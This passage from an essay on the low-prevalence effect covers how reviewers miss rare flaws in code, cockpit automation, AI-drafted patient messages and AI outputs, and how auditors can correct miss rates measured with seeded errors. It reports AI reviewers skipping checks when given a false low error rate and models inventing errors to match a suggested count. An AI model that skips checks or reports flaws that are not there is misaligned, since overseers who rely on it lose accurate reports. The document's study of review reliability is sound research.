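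*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which everyone missed one. These came from 404,878 reviews for Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, so known security defects appeared in roughly one review in 450. The real share must be higher, because this count excludes undiscovered defects.

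Paul and colleagues found the caught defects by searching review comments for keywords, and the missed ones by tracing later security fixes back to the code that caused the problem. Each method overlooks some defects, and not necessarily the same share, so counting 374 missed defects out of 890 does not establish that reviewers missed 42%.

Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when the review took longer and when the code was meant to fix a bug. They were more likely to miss one when the change involved many directories, when developers had already changed the file many times, and, to the researchers' surprise, when the reviewer had done more reviews.

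The low-prevalence effect would produce some of this. Someone who has approved thousands of harmless changes may expect the next one to be harmless too, and a bug fix is a sign that something has already gone wrong. But busy reviewers may also have less time for each change, or get the most complicated ones. Long reviews might even result from catching defects, since the author then has to correct the code and resubmit it. Reviewers also caught defects visible in a few lines more often than those that required running the code or understanding a larger part of the program.

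### How reading differs from visual search

Readers can tell when they have reached the end of a text, whereas people searching a cluttered image can't easily tell when they have checked everything. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect by preventing some search errors. It won't remove the effect, because Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) conclude that answering too quickly explains only part of it even in visual search. People who turned virtual cubes to look for letters also uncovered nearly every face, yet still missed rare letters more often than common ones. Readers who expect no flaws may also skim to the last line without following the argument.

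Flaws in text also have no fixed appearance. Someone looking for a letter T can direct their eyes to likely shapes, but a false sentence usually looks like a true one. This probably strengthens the low-prevalence effect for flaws that reviewers would recognise but don't usually look for, such as the missing input checks in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, and weakens it for flaws that they wouldn't recognise at any prevalence.

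Suppose a reviewer misses half the inserted errors, and four-fifths of those misses are errors they don't know enough to recognise. Of every 100 errors, then, the reviewer can't recognise 40 and misses 10 of the other 60. If z(hit rate) falls by 0.5 for all errors once errors are no longer inserted, the miss rate rises from 50% to 69%. If it falls only for the recognisable errors, the miss rate rises to about 59%. An auditor could estimate how many misses are of each kind by showing reviewers the errors they missed and asking whether they understand what is wrong, although people may overstate what they would have recognised.

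Most search displays contain one target or none, but a document can contain several flaws, so prevalence depends on what the reviewer thinks of as an item. In the code that Braz and colleagues used in 2022, every change was flawed but only about 1% of the lines were. If 0.5% of pages contain an error and the errors are independent, about 5% of ten-page reports contain at least one. Reviewers who think in terms of whole reports will expect to find an error more often than those who think in terms of pages, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

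Counting flawed reports rather than flawed pages doesn't necessarily make the auditor's correction smaller. If seeding raises the share of flawed pages from 0.5% to 5.5%, the log odds against a page being flawed fall by 2.45. The share of flawed ten-page reports rises from 5% to 43%, and the log odds against a report being flawed fall by about 2.7. So for short reports, at least, the choice of unit affects the expected miss rate more than the change caused by seeding.

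A search for a single target ends when the target is found, but a document can contain several flaws, and finding one can change how the reviewer reads the rest, because flaws tend to cluster. Suppose 5% of reports come from careless writers who make a mistake in 20% of their paragraphs, and the other writers make one in 0.1%. The chance of a mistake in a given paragraph is about 1%. Once the reviewer has found one, there is a 91% chance that the writer is careless, and the chance of a mistake in each remaining paragraph rises to about 18%. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect for every flaw after the first, unless the reviewer feels that one flaw is enough and stops looking. For the same reason, five inserted errors in one report are probably easier to catch than one in each of five reports.

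Finally, it is hard to be sure that a document is sound. A searcher who wrongly reports a gun can open the bag and see that there isn't one, but a reviewer who wrongly calls a summary misleading may never find out. The reviewer may then count the mistake as another flaw found, which makes flaws seem more common than they are.

This should weaken the effect, possibly by a lot. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flaws, wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, and believes every flag was correct. At a natural prevalence of 0.5%, the reviewer flags about 5.4% of outputs. If seeds raise the true prevalence to 5.5%, the reviewer flags about 9.1%, so flaws seem less than twice as common even though they are eleven times as common. If the criterion follows this apparent prevalence at the laboratory rate of 0.2, removing the seeds raises the miss rate from 20% to about 23%, compared with 36% for a reviewer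 who knows the true prevalence.

Code reviewers often get feedback, because the author may answer a comment with "Good catch" or explain why the code is correct. Reviewers can learn from these replies how rare real flaws are, so prevalence may affect their miss rate more than it affects the miss rate of someone who marks AI outputs and gets no feedback.

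## People and AI models checking automated outputs

When a machine produces the work under review, prevalence is the machine's error rate. A better machine makes fewer errors, but people may then miss a larger share of them. Psychologists found signs of this in simulated cockpits in the early 1990s. More recently, AI models have begun checking other AI models' work. An error rate stated in their instructions can affect how they respond, though they may never experience that rate over a series of cases.

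### Monitoring a system that rarely fails

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an experiment in which people watched an automated system for failures. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people noticed substantially fewer failures if reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, however, they noticed failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

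Parasuraman and colleagues called this lapse complacency. It resembles the low-prevalence effect, but people searching for letters or tools miss rare targets even when they have nothing else to do. The cockpit results fit the optimal-checking theory better, because someone with no other task neglects nothing by looking at a gauge. Someone who checks AI outputs between other duties may therefore miss far more than someone who only checks, even at the same prevalence. Seeding errors intermittently might also keep reviewers alert by making a system with constant reliability seem variable.

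In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested whether people would notice an automation failure that happened only once in a 30-minute session. Some people handled tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring at the same time, some did only the monitoring, and others did a simple visual vigilance task. Among people with all three flight tasks, more noticed the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes than if it came in the last 10. The same was true of the vigilance task. People who did only the monitoring noticed the failure equally often early and late.

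Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, varied the reliability of the system being monitored. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As reliability rose, they trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels of reliability they monitored it very poorly. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system. Similarly, in the Chromium OS records, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a security defect. An audit of newly hired reviewers could therefore understate the miss rate of experienced ones.

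### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

Some American hospitals use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through the hospital's website. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 such drafts, 4 of which (22%) contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor corrected all four.

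Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed messages unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

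Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Their experiment can't test this explanation, because it used only one error rate. The doctors had only eighteen drafts in which to learn that errors were rare, so any complacency probably came from what they already believed about AI. Rarity also can't easily explain a miss rate of two-thirds at a prevalence of 22%, since volunteers searching for tools missed less than a fifth at a prevalence of 10%.

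It is hard to say whether errors were unusually common in the experiment, because the natural rate depends on what counts as an error. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran two automated checks on 1,570 real drafts at Stanford. One flagged 350 and the other 307. A doctor then reviewed 100 drafts, about half of them flagged, and found errors in 57. Even if every flagged draft was flawed, at least 7 of the other 50 were too, which implies that at least about 30% of all drafts had errors. But the list of 59 kinds of error included a lack of empathy and replies that were too short.

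Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, reported much lower figures in 2024 for errors that could cause harm. Its researchers had GPT-4 answer questions from invented cancer patients, and cancer specialists reviewed the answers.

| What counts as an error | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Errors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues | 22% |
| Anything flagged by the automated checks at Stanford | 20–22% |
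| Anything a doctor found in the Stanford drafts | At least about 30% (estimate) |
| Could put the patient at risk if sent unedited | 7.1% |
| Could put the patient at risk of death if sent unedited | 0.6% |

By the broadest definition, errors were rarer in the experiment than in ordinary drafts, so the low-prevalence effect would not make the measured miss rate too low. But life-threatening errors were more common in the experiment. The blood clot and the diabetic emergency made up 2 of the 18 drafts, or 11%, about 18 times the 0.6% in the Mass General Brigham study. Like these two, most of the natural errors in that 0.6% were failures to tell a patient to seek care urgently. Fifteen of the 20 doctors (75%) missed the diabetic emergency. If z(hit rate) falls by 0.2 per unit of log odds, as in the searches for tools, about 90% would miss such an error at a prevalence of 0.6%. This is a long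 extrapolation from one message, and the 0.6% comes from an older model and a different group of patients.

There is no agreed figure to replace these. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, whose evaluation methods varied widely. In several trials with real patients, clinicians used only about 12% to 36% of the drafts. If clinicians discard the worst drafts at a glance, errors will be rarer in the drafts they edit and send.

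### Experiments on noticing an AI's errors

Few recent experiments vary how often an AI system is wrong and measure how many of its errors people notice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw one, three or five errors, but it measured their trust in the AI, by how much they would bid to use it, rather than how many errors they noticed.

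*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts detected errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so an auditor could nearly double the measured hit rate by planting bigger errors. The experts also seldom revised their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI's. The miss rate could therefore depend heavily on whether an auditor counts an error as caught when the reviewer doubts it or only when the reviewer corrects it.

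*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes people overseeing AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which are faults that cause no visible failure. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If the tasks were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but the samples are small. People were often very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this.

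If closer scrutiny fades that fast, an auditor who reveals each missed seed immediately will mainly improve the checking of the next item. That would differ from the skin-lesion experiments described earlier, where the effect of a block with feedback outlasted a two-hour break. But a checker learns much less about prevalence from one visible failure than from a whole block of answers.

#### AI cues in mammograms

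In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer, using AI cues. The seven conditions differed in how accurate the cues were and whether people knew their accuracy. Knowing the cues' accuracy made people's decisions worse. Telling human checkers an AI's error rate therefore doesn't always help them, although it should help an ideal observer.

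Like an email filter, an accurate AI system also makes targets rarer among the images it doesn't mark. If it marked 10 of the 12 cancers and nothing else, only 2 of the other 190 images would contain a cancer, so the prevalence would fall from 6% to about 1%.

The order of checking also seems to matter. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) notes that correct cues help people search and incorrect ones hinder them. In one experiment, some people searched each mammogram before seeing the cues, while others saw the cues from the start. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. *The message matters* reports that changing an AI system's yes-or-no recommendations also affected how well people detected rare cancers.

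### An AI reviewer with a stated error rate

An AI model can also do the checking. In October 2026, Lijo tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of short draft financial briefs. Each draft had nine figures, giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period or another company. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every line.

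According to the reviewer's instructions, a lookup takes 3 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours. Checking everything in a draft would therefore take 27 minutes, which saves time on average compared with checking nothing if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 ÷ 600) contain an error.

In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate. The reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of these reviews. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. It checked every line in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all of them at 10% or higher. The average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the optimal-checking theory predicts, but only because the reviewer checked everything in more of the reviews.

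Looking up one figure was better overall than checking everything or nothing. With a single lookup, the reviewer caught about a third of the errors, because it picked the incorrect figure twice as often as a random lookup would have. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup takes 3 minutes and leaves about 20 minutes of expected harm from undetected errors, for a total of about 23 minutes, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for no check.

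Lijo then put errors in 30% of the drafts but told the reviewer the error rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 9 briefs, or 22.5%. Only 12 of the drafts contained an error, so the miss rate was 75%. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate with the same drafts, no wrong figure got through.

The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. In the terms used for visual search, all its misses were search errors rather than identification errors. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference, and wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

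These results come from one model and one independent researcher. The instructions stated the costs, so the reviewer may simply have done the arithmetic, and a model without stated costs might behave differently. Lijo fixed the design before the main run but did not register it with an outside body. The reviews at a truthful rate of 2% included no flawed drafts, and those at 5% included only one, so they provide no useful miss rate at low prevalence. Each review was also a separate session, so the reviewer could not learn from experience that errors were rare.

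Updating the instructions to match a seeded batch could still badly mislead an auditor. In the running example, seeding raises prevalence from 0.5% to 5.5%, which crosses this reviewer's break-even point of 4.5%. With 5.5% in its instructions, the reviewer would probably check every line in more than half of its reviews and miss less than half of the errors, whereas with 0.5% it would probably check almost nothing and miss nearly all of them. If the auditor left the instructions at 0.5% during the audit, the audit would correctly measure that high miss rate.

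#### A suggested number of errors

Instructions can also change what a model flags as an error. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six AI models 123 passages, each with three to seven language errors. Some prompts gave no error count, while others gave the true count or one that was two too high or two too low.

When the number of errors suggested in the prompt went up by four, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average. Two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more, but they undercounted regardless of the suggested number, so this doesn't show that they were better at judging the text. Given a passage with four errors and a prompt that suggested six, GPT-4o made one valid correction and listed five errors that weren't there.

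In a test on 83 passages, telling the models the true number of errors raised their score for matching that number by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. Suggesting a count therefore seems mostly to shift the model's criterion, so that it reports more or fewer errors on much the same evidence. In Lijo's experiment, the stated rate instead changed how much the reviewer looked up, which is closer to a shift in the quitting threshold.

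Yang recommends leaving expected counts out of the prompt. An auditor who inserts five errors into a report and asks a model to find five gives the model part of the answer.

### Stated and experienced error rates

Reviewers can be given a stated error rate in their instructions, or they can learn an experienced error rate by working through many items. The human annotators tested by Epping and colleagues could learn from experience in this way when the share of blast cells in their check images changed.

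Many AI reviewers judge each item in a fresh context, a new session that contains only the instructions and that item. Such a model can act on an error rate stated in its instructions, but it can't learn the rate from earlier items. When Lijo gave the reviewer no information about the drafter, the model checked every line of 20 drafts, all of which were correct. A person might have become less careful well before the twentieth draft, but the model began each review with no memory of the others.

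Adding flawed items to a batch can't change how this kind of reviewer treats the natural flaws in other items, so its miss rate on seeded flaws needs no correction for prevalence if the instructions stay the same. A correction may be needed if the model reviews many items in one session, keeps notes between sessions or receives further training on its results. Lijo's isolated sessions don't show whether a model in those conditions would become stricter as flaws became rarer.

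A model that doesn't adapt to rarity can also raise too many false alarms. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 AI models reviewed computer hardware designs written as code, one at a time, half of which had a bug. The models missed 59 of 1,368 buggy designs (4%) and rejected 325 of 1,368 correct ones (24%). At a natural prevalence of 0.5%, those rates would produce about 49 false alarms for every bug found. A human reviewer who received feedback would probably start to flag fewer designs, and would then miss more bugs.

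If the engineers who run an AI reviewer tire of false alarms, they may tell the model to report only clear errors, which will probably raise its miss rate. The error prevalence that the engineers experienced would then affect the model through its instructions, and a miss rate measured with inserted errors before the change would no longer apply.

Rewording the instructions may shift the criterion without making the model better at telling flawed items from sound ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that compared medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models could often tell when a note contained added or altered information but did little better than chance when something was missing. New wording and repeated votes changed how often the models flagged a problem but did not make them usefully better at detecting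 omissions.

Detection improved when the researchers had the AI list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the flawed notes with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, and another caught 24.6% with a rate of 2.7%. Both versions have a d′ of about 1.2, so most of the difference between their miss rates comes from the criterion. Fox and colleagues also point out that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. As in Litvak's test, seeds without omissions would hide an AI reviewer's difficulty with that kind of error, but they would distort the results for doctors less.

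Planted flaws can also be easier to find than natural ones. On the same 42 hardware designs, the models Mahmud tested missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. This bias is separate from the low-prevalence effect but, like that effect, it often makes the measured miss rate too low.

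## Correcting a miss rate to natural prevalence

Even if inserted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones, the miss rate on them applies only at the prevalence the reviewer experienced. To estimate the miss rate in ordinary work, an auditor has to either assume or collect evidence about how the reviewer's behavior will change once the inserted flaws are gone.

In a hypothetical audit, inserted flaws raise prevalence from 1% to about 20%. The reviewer catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound items. In an earlier month with no inserted flaws, the same reviewer found 8 flaws. The auditor wants to know how many flaws that month's work actually contained.

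### Moving the criterion

The simplest correction keeps d′ fixed and moves only the criterion, c:

1. Check every flag on an unseeded item, so that natural flaws the reviewer found don't count as false alarms.
2. Calculate d′ and c from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Here d′ is about 2.49 and c is about 0.40.
3. Work out how far an ideal observer would raise c. The log odds against a flaw are 1.39 at a prevalence of 20% and 4.60 at 1%. Dividing the difference by d′ gives a rise of 1.29.
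4. Decide what fraction of that rise the reviewer will make, and add it to c.
5. Calculate the new hit rate, which is Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x.
6. Divide the number of flaws found in ordinary work by the new hit rate.

| Share of the ideal shift | c | Miss rate at 1% | False alarm rate at 1% | Total flaws if the reviewer found 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
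| None | 0.40 | 20% | 5% | 10 |
| Half | 1.05 | 42% | 1.1% | About 14 |
| All | 1.69 | 67% | 0.17% | About 24 |

The estimated number of flaws the reviewer missed is 2, 6 or 16, depending entirely on the shift chosen in step 4. Sampling error matters less. If the hit rate of 80% came from 200 seeds, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 74% to 85%. That would put the middle estimate of the miss rate between 33% and 52%, while the choice of shift moves the estimate from 20% to 67%.

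Step 3 also requires the natural prevalence, which the auditor can't calculate without the number of flaws the reviewer missed. If the ordinary month had 1,000 items, 24 flaws would mean a prevalence of 2.4%, not 1%. The auditor can repeat the calculation until the prevalence used in step 3 matches the total from step 6. In this example, the result is about 13 flaws with half the ideal shift and 19 with the full shift.

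#### How large a shift to assume

Studies that measured the same people or the same targets at two prevalences show how well each assumption would have worked. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people searched displays at 50% and 10% prevalence. At 10%, their hit rate fell from 58% to 40% and their false alarm rate from 2% to 0.4%. The table applies the six steps to their results at 50% prevalence and to the results of the radiologists Evans and colleagues tested.

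| | Miss rate at 50% | Predicted with half the shift | Predicted with the full shift | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, 10% prevalence | 42% | 61% | 78% | 60% |
| Radiologists, about 1% prevalence | 12% | 54% | 92% | 30% |

Half the ideal shift is almost exactly right for the volunteers but much too large for the radiologists, whose criterion rose by only about 17% of the ideal amount. An auditor who knew that figure would still have predicted a miss rate of 23%, when the actual rate was 30%, because the radiologists' d′ was also lower in the clinic. The change of setting makes this a hard test of the formula, but an auditor who applies results from a special exercise to ordinary work faces the same problem.

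The correction can instead use the rates at which z(hit rate) fell in earlier experiments, without reference to an ideal observer. The laboratory drop of 0.2 per unit of log odds gives a miss rate of 42% in the example, the same as assuming half the ideal shift. The drops of 0.11 to 0.15 found for radiologists and cytologists give 31% to 36%.

#### Measuring the shift from false alarms

An auditor can often replace the guess in step 4 with a measurement. The miss rate in ordinary work is hard to measure because nobody knows where the missed flaws are. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure because any false alarms are among the items the reviewer flagged, and almost all the other items are sound. If an expert checks the flags from 1,000 ordinary items and finds that 11 were wrong, the false alarm rate is about 1.1%. With d′ fixed at 2.49, that implies a c of 1.05 and a miss rate of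 42%. But the count of 11 is small enough that its uncertainty alone makes any miss rate from about 33% to 52% plausible.

This method works fairly well for the volunteers. Their false alarm rate at 10% prevalence predicts a miss rate of 65%, and they missed 60% of targets. The method fails for the radiologists. They flagged 20% of the healthy women in the clinic, which predicts a miss rate of 17%, little more than half the true rate. If they searched less thoroughly in the clinic, as their lower d′ suggests, their false alarm rate was a poor guide to how much they overlooked.

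### Seeding at several rates

Instead of borrowing a shift from other people's experiments, an auditor can measure part of it by seeding at several rates and seeing how the miss rate changes. A suitable model is

z(hit rate) = a + r − b × ln[(1 − p)/p]

where p is the experienced prevalence, a is the same for everyone, r is how far a particular reviewer is above or below average, and b is how quickly detection falls as flaws become rarer.

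Without the r term, if the weakest reviewers happened to work on the batches with the fewest seeds, their misses would look like a low-prevalence effect. People do differ consistently. In the experiment with 141 volunteers, accuracy at 50% prevalence helped to predict accuracy at 10%. The best precaution is to have every reviewer work at every rate. With enough seeds for each person, the auditor can also let b vary between reviewers.

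Suppose a group of reviewers sees 200 flaws at each of three prevalences and misses 20% of them when prevalence is 20%, 25% when it is 10%, and 30% when it is 5%. The fitted value of b is about 0.2. The next table shows the model's predictions, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Experienced prevalence | Predicted miss rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (tested) | 20% | 15–25% |
| 10% (tested) | 25% | 22–28% |
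| 5% (tested) | 30% | 24–36% |
| 2% | 37% | 26–49% |
| 1% | 42% | 27–59% |
| 0.5% | 48% | 27–69% |

The interval is 12 percentage points wide at the lowest rate tested and 32 points wide at 1%. It widens because a small error in b has more effect the further the auditor extrapolates. Testing a lower rate would narrow it considerably. With 300 flaws at 20% prevalence and 300 at 2%, the interval at 1% would be about 15 points wide (35% to 50%), but reviewers would have to read about 16,500 items instead of 7,000.

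Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the line stays straight on the logarithmic scale. A line fitted to the raw percentages matches the three measured miss rates to within about one percentage point, but predicts a miss rate of 32% at a prevalence of 1%, rather than 42%. The audit data aren't enough to determine which is right. The logarithmic curve that Mitroff and Biggs fitted to their phone-game data supports the higher figure, but detection fell much faster there than in the laboratory. If b doubled to 0.4 below a prevalence of 5%, the miss rate at 1% would be 55%. Some extrapolation is always necessary, because seeding adds flaws and so keeps even the lowest experienced prevalence above the natural one.

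The reviewers must also adapt to each new rate before the auditor starts counting. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, 48 students played firefighters who had to remove explosive cylinders from a burning building. They trained with an average of two or six explosive cylinders among the 25 in each building. Before the test, the researchers told them truthfully whether the number would change. When the number of explosives fell after training, students removed more of them, and more harmless cylinders, than when it stayed about the same. They seem to have relied more on their experience than on what they were told.

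If an auditor lowered the seeding rate too quickly, reviewers would keep the looser criterion they had learned at the higher rate, making both the measured b and the correction too small. To reduce this, the auditor can discard the results from the start of each batch and have some reviewers go from high rates to low ones while others do the reverse. If the two groups have different miss rates at the same prevalence, the batches were too short.

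A value of b measured with feedback may not apply without it. Caruso and colleagues tested whether trial-level feedback changed the relationship between prevalence and the criterion and found no significant difference. But their estimate was far too imprecise to rule one out, because its margin of error was more than twice as large as the relationship itself.

Becker and colleagues found that added targets mainly help people find similar ones, so the correction applies most clearly to flaws that resemble the seeds. An auditor who seeded only invented citations but applied the full correction to arithmetic errors would probably overestimate how many arithmetic errors reviewers miss.

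### Using confidence ratings

An auditor can get several combinations of hit rate and false alarm rate, instead of just one, by asking the reviewer for confidence ratings rather than a verdict of "flawed" or "sound". The reviewer rates each item, for example from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly flawed). The auditor then calculates what the hit rate and false alarm rate would have been if the reviewer had flagged only the items rated 6, then those rated 5 or 6, and so on. Six ratings give five combinations, which trace out the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The auditor can then read off the miss rate for a stricter criterion than the one the reviewer used.

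If the impressions from flawed and sound items are normally distributed, plotting z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate) gives a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation for sound items divided by that for flawed items. The formula for d′ requires a slope of 1, but in baggage screening the slope is usually much lower.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, measured the slope in two ways. In one experiment, 124 airport screeners examined 128 X-ray images of bags, half with a prohibited item, and rated their confidence in each answer. The average slope was 0.54. In another, 31 screeners judged some bags as they would at work and others under an instruction to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Ten of them hardly changed how often they rejected bags, so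 the researchers left them out of the analysis. Under the instruction, the other 21 found more of the items they knew from training (90% instead of 79%) and raised more false alarms (25% instead of 9%). Their individual slopes averaged 0.62 for the familiar items and 0.49 for unfamiliar ones.

Their measured d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 under the cautious instruction, which would suggest that they had become worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. A measure that allows for unequal spreads,

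d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

hardly changed when Sterchi and colleagues set s to 0.6.

A likely reason for the low slope is that some prohibited items are obvious and others are very hard to see, so dangerous bags vary more in how suspicious they look than harmless ones do. Raising the criterion then removes false alarms quickly but loses hits slowly, because many of the dangerous bags look far more suspicious than the cut-off. In the worked example, this makes a large difference:

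| False alarm rate in ordinary work | Miss rate, slope 1 | Miss rate, slope 0.6 | Miss rate, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.1% | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| 0.17% | 67% | 47% | 42% |

With a slope of 0.6, the 8 flaws the reviewer found imply totals of about 12 and 15 in the last two rows, compared with 14 and 24 if the slope is 1. The formula for the ideal shift also relies on equal spreads. An auditor who finds a slope well below 1 should therefore measure the false alarm rate in ordinary work and read the miss rate off the line at that point, instead of calculating how far an ideal observer would move.

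Nobody has established the slope for reviewers of text. Sterchi and colleagues warn that it may vary between tasks and between people, and they expect it to approach 1 when targets are very hard to detect. They recommend calculating results with slopes of 0.5 and 1 and treating the two results as limits. A slope measured on seeds could also be wrong. If an auditor writes flaws that are all about equally hard to find and natural flaws vary more in difficulty, the measured slope will be too close to 1.

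Ratings provide the least information about strict criteria, which matter most in ordinary review. A false alarm rate of 0.17% means only one or two false alarms among the audit's 800 sound items, so the auditor has to assume that the line stays straight at that end.

A more serious problem is that reviewers can't rate a flaw as suspicious if they never looked at it. Ratings show what would happen if reviewers demanded more evidence, but not what would happen if they also searched less. When Sterchi and colleagues tracked screeners' eyes, the cautious instruction made no clear difference to how often the screeners looked at the prohibited items. Their answers apparently changed because they judged what they saw differently. Rarity, by contrast, can affect both searching and judging. Sterchi and colleagues say it is an open question whether confidence ratings can reliably predict the effect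 of a change in prevalence.

### Separating skipped flaws from accepted ones

To include changes in searching, the auditor can treat the hit rate as a product:

hit rate = share of flaws inspected × share recognised once inspected

Software can record which files a reviewer opened, which pages appeared on the screen and for how long. Because the auditor knows where the seeds are, they can use these logs to count the missed seeds that the reviewer never reached. In ordinary work the auditor doesn't know where the flaws are, but can still see what share of the material the reviewer inspected. If flaws are equally likely to be anywhere, that is also the share of flaws inspected.

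Suppose the reviewer in the example inspected 90% of the seeds and recognised 89% of those, which gives the hit rate of 80%. The logs show that in ordinary work the reviewer inspected only 75% of the material. If recognition stays at 89%, the reviewer will miss 33% of natural flaws. If the criterion also becomes stricter by 0.65, half the ideal shift, recognition falls to 72% and the miss rate rises to 46%. The logs measure the change in inspection, but the auditor still has to estimate the change in recognition by one of the other methods.

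Inspection probably changes with prevalence. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer. The difficulty of the seeds also matters. When Becker and colleagues arranged for people to come across targets after about two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds sooner than in a control experiment, a reduction of 25%. Easy seeds could therefore make a reviewer inspect less during the audit than in ordinary work, even though seeds tend to have the opposite effect.

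Without logs, an auditor might try to use reading time to infer what share of flaws a reviewer inspected. In the search model that Lijo used, the chance that a reviewer has come across a flaw after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ). A reviewer who inspects 90% of flaws in 4 minutes has a κ of about 1.7 minutes, and would inspect 75% if reading time were cut to 2.4 minutes.

Reading time can be misleading, however. Under the cautious instruction, screeners in the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues took an average of 11.2 seconds to pass a harmless bag instead of 6.8, but they were no more likely to look at the prohibited items. They may have spent the extra time thinking about objects they would have looked at anyway.

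Records of where people look contain errors. When the same screeners worked normally, they looked directly at about 71% of the familiar prohibited items but found 79%, so they must have noticed some items without looking straight at them, or the equipment failed to record some of their glances. A log of opened pages can have the opposite error, because people can open a page without reading it, much as some people may have turned a letter on a virtual cube into view without looking at it. If we relied on the log, we would class such misses as failures of recognition.

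The assumption that flaws are equally likely to appear anywhere can also be wrong. Reviewers skip the parts they think are safe, and if they are right, skipping a quarter of the material will make them miss much less than a quarter of the flaws. An auditor can test whether they are right by comparing where reviewers found natural flaws in the past with where they now spend their time.

### Rechecking ordinary work

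All these methods start from seeds, but an auditor can instead have independent experts recheck a random sample of ordinary work, including items that the reviewer passed. The experts shouldn't know what the reviewer decided. If the reviewer passed M items and the experts find flaws in a share f of the passed items they recheck, the reviewer missed about f × M flaws. The miss rate is that number divided by the sum of the missed flaws and the confirmed flaws that the reviewer found.

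This needs large samples, because passed items are even less likely to be flawed than ordinary ones. *SemReuse* (2026), which deals with checking stored answers to natural-language database queries, gives a useful bound. If at least A of M passed items are flawed, the chance that a random sample of m contains none of them is at most

(1 − A/M)^m

Suppose reviewers find 800 flaws in 100,000 ordinary outputs and pass about 99,000 outputs. The table uses the three miss rates from the worked example.

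| True miss rate | Flaws missed | Share of passed outputs that are flawed | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including a flaw | Flaws expected in a sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 0.2% | About 1,500 | 6 |
| 42% | About 580 | 0.6% | About 500 | 18 |
| 67% | About 1,650 | 1.7% | About 180 | 50 |

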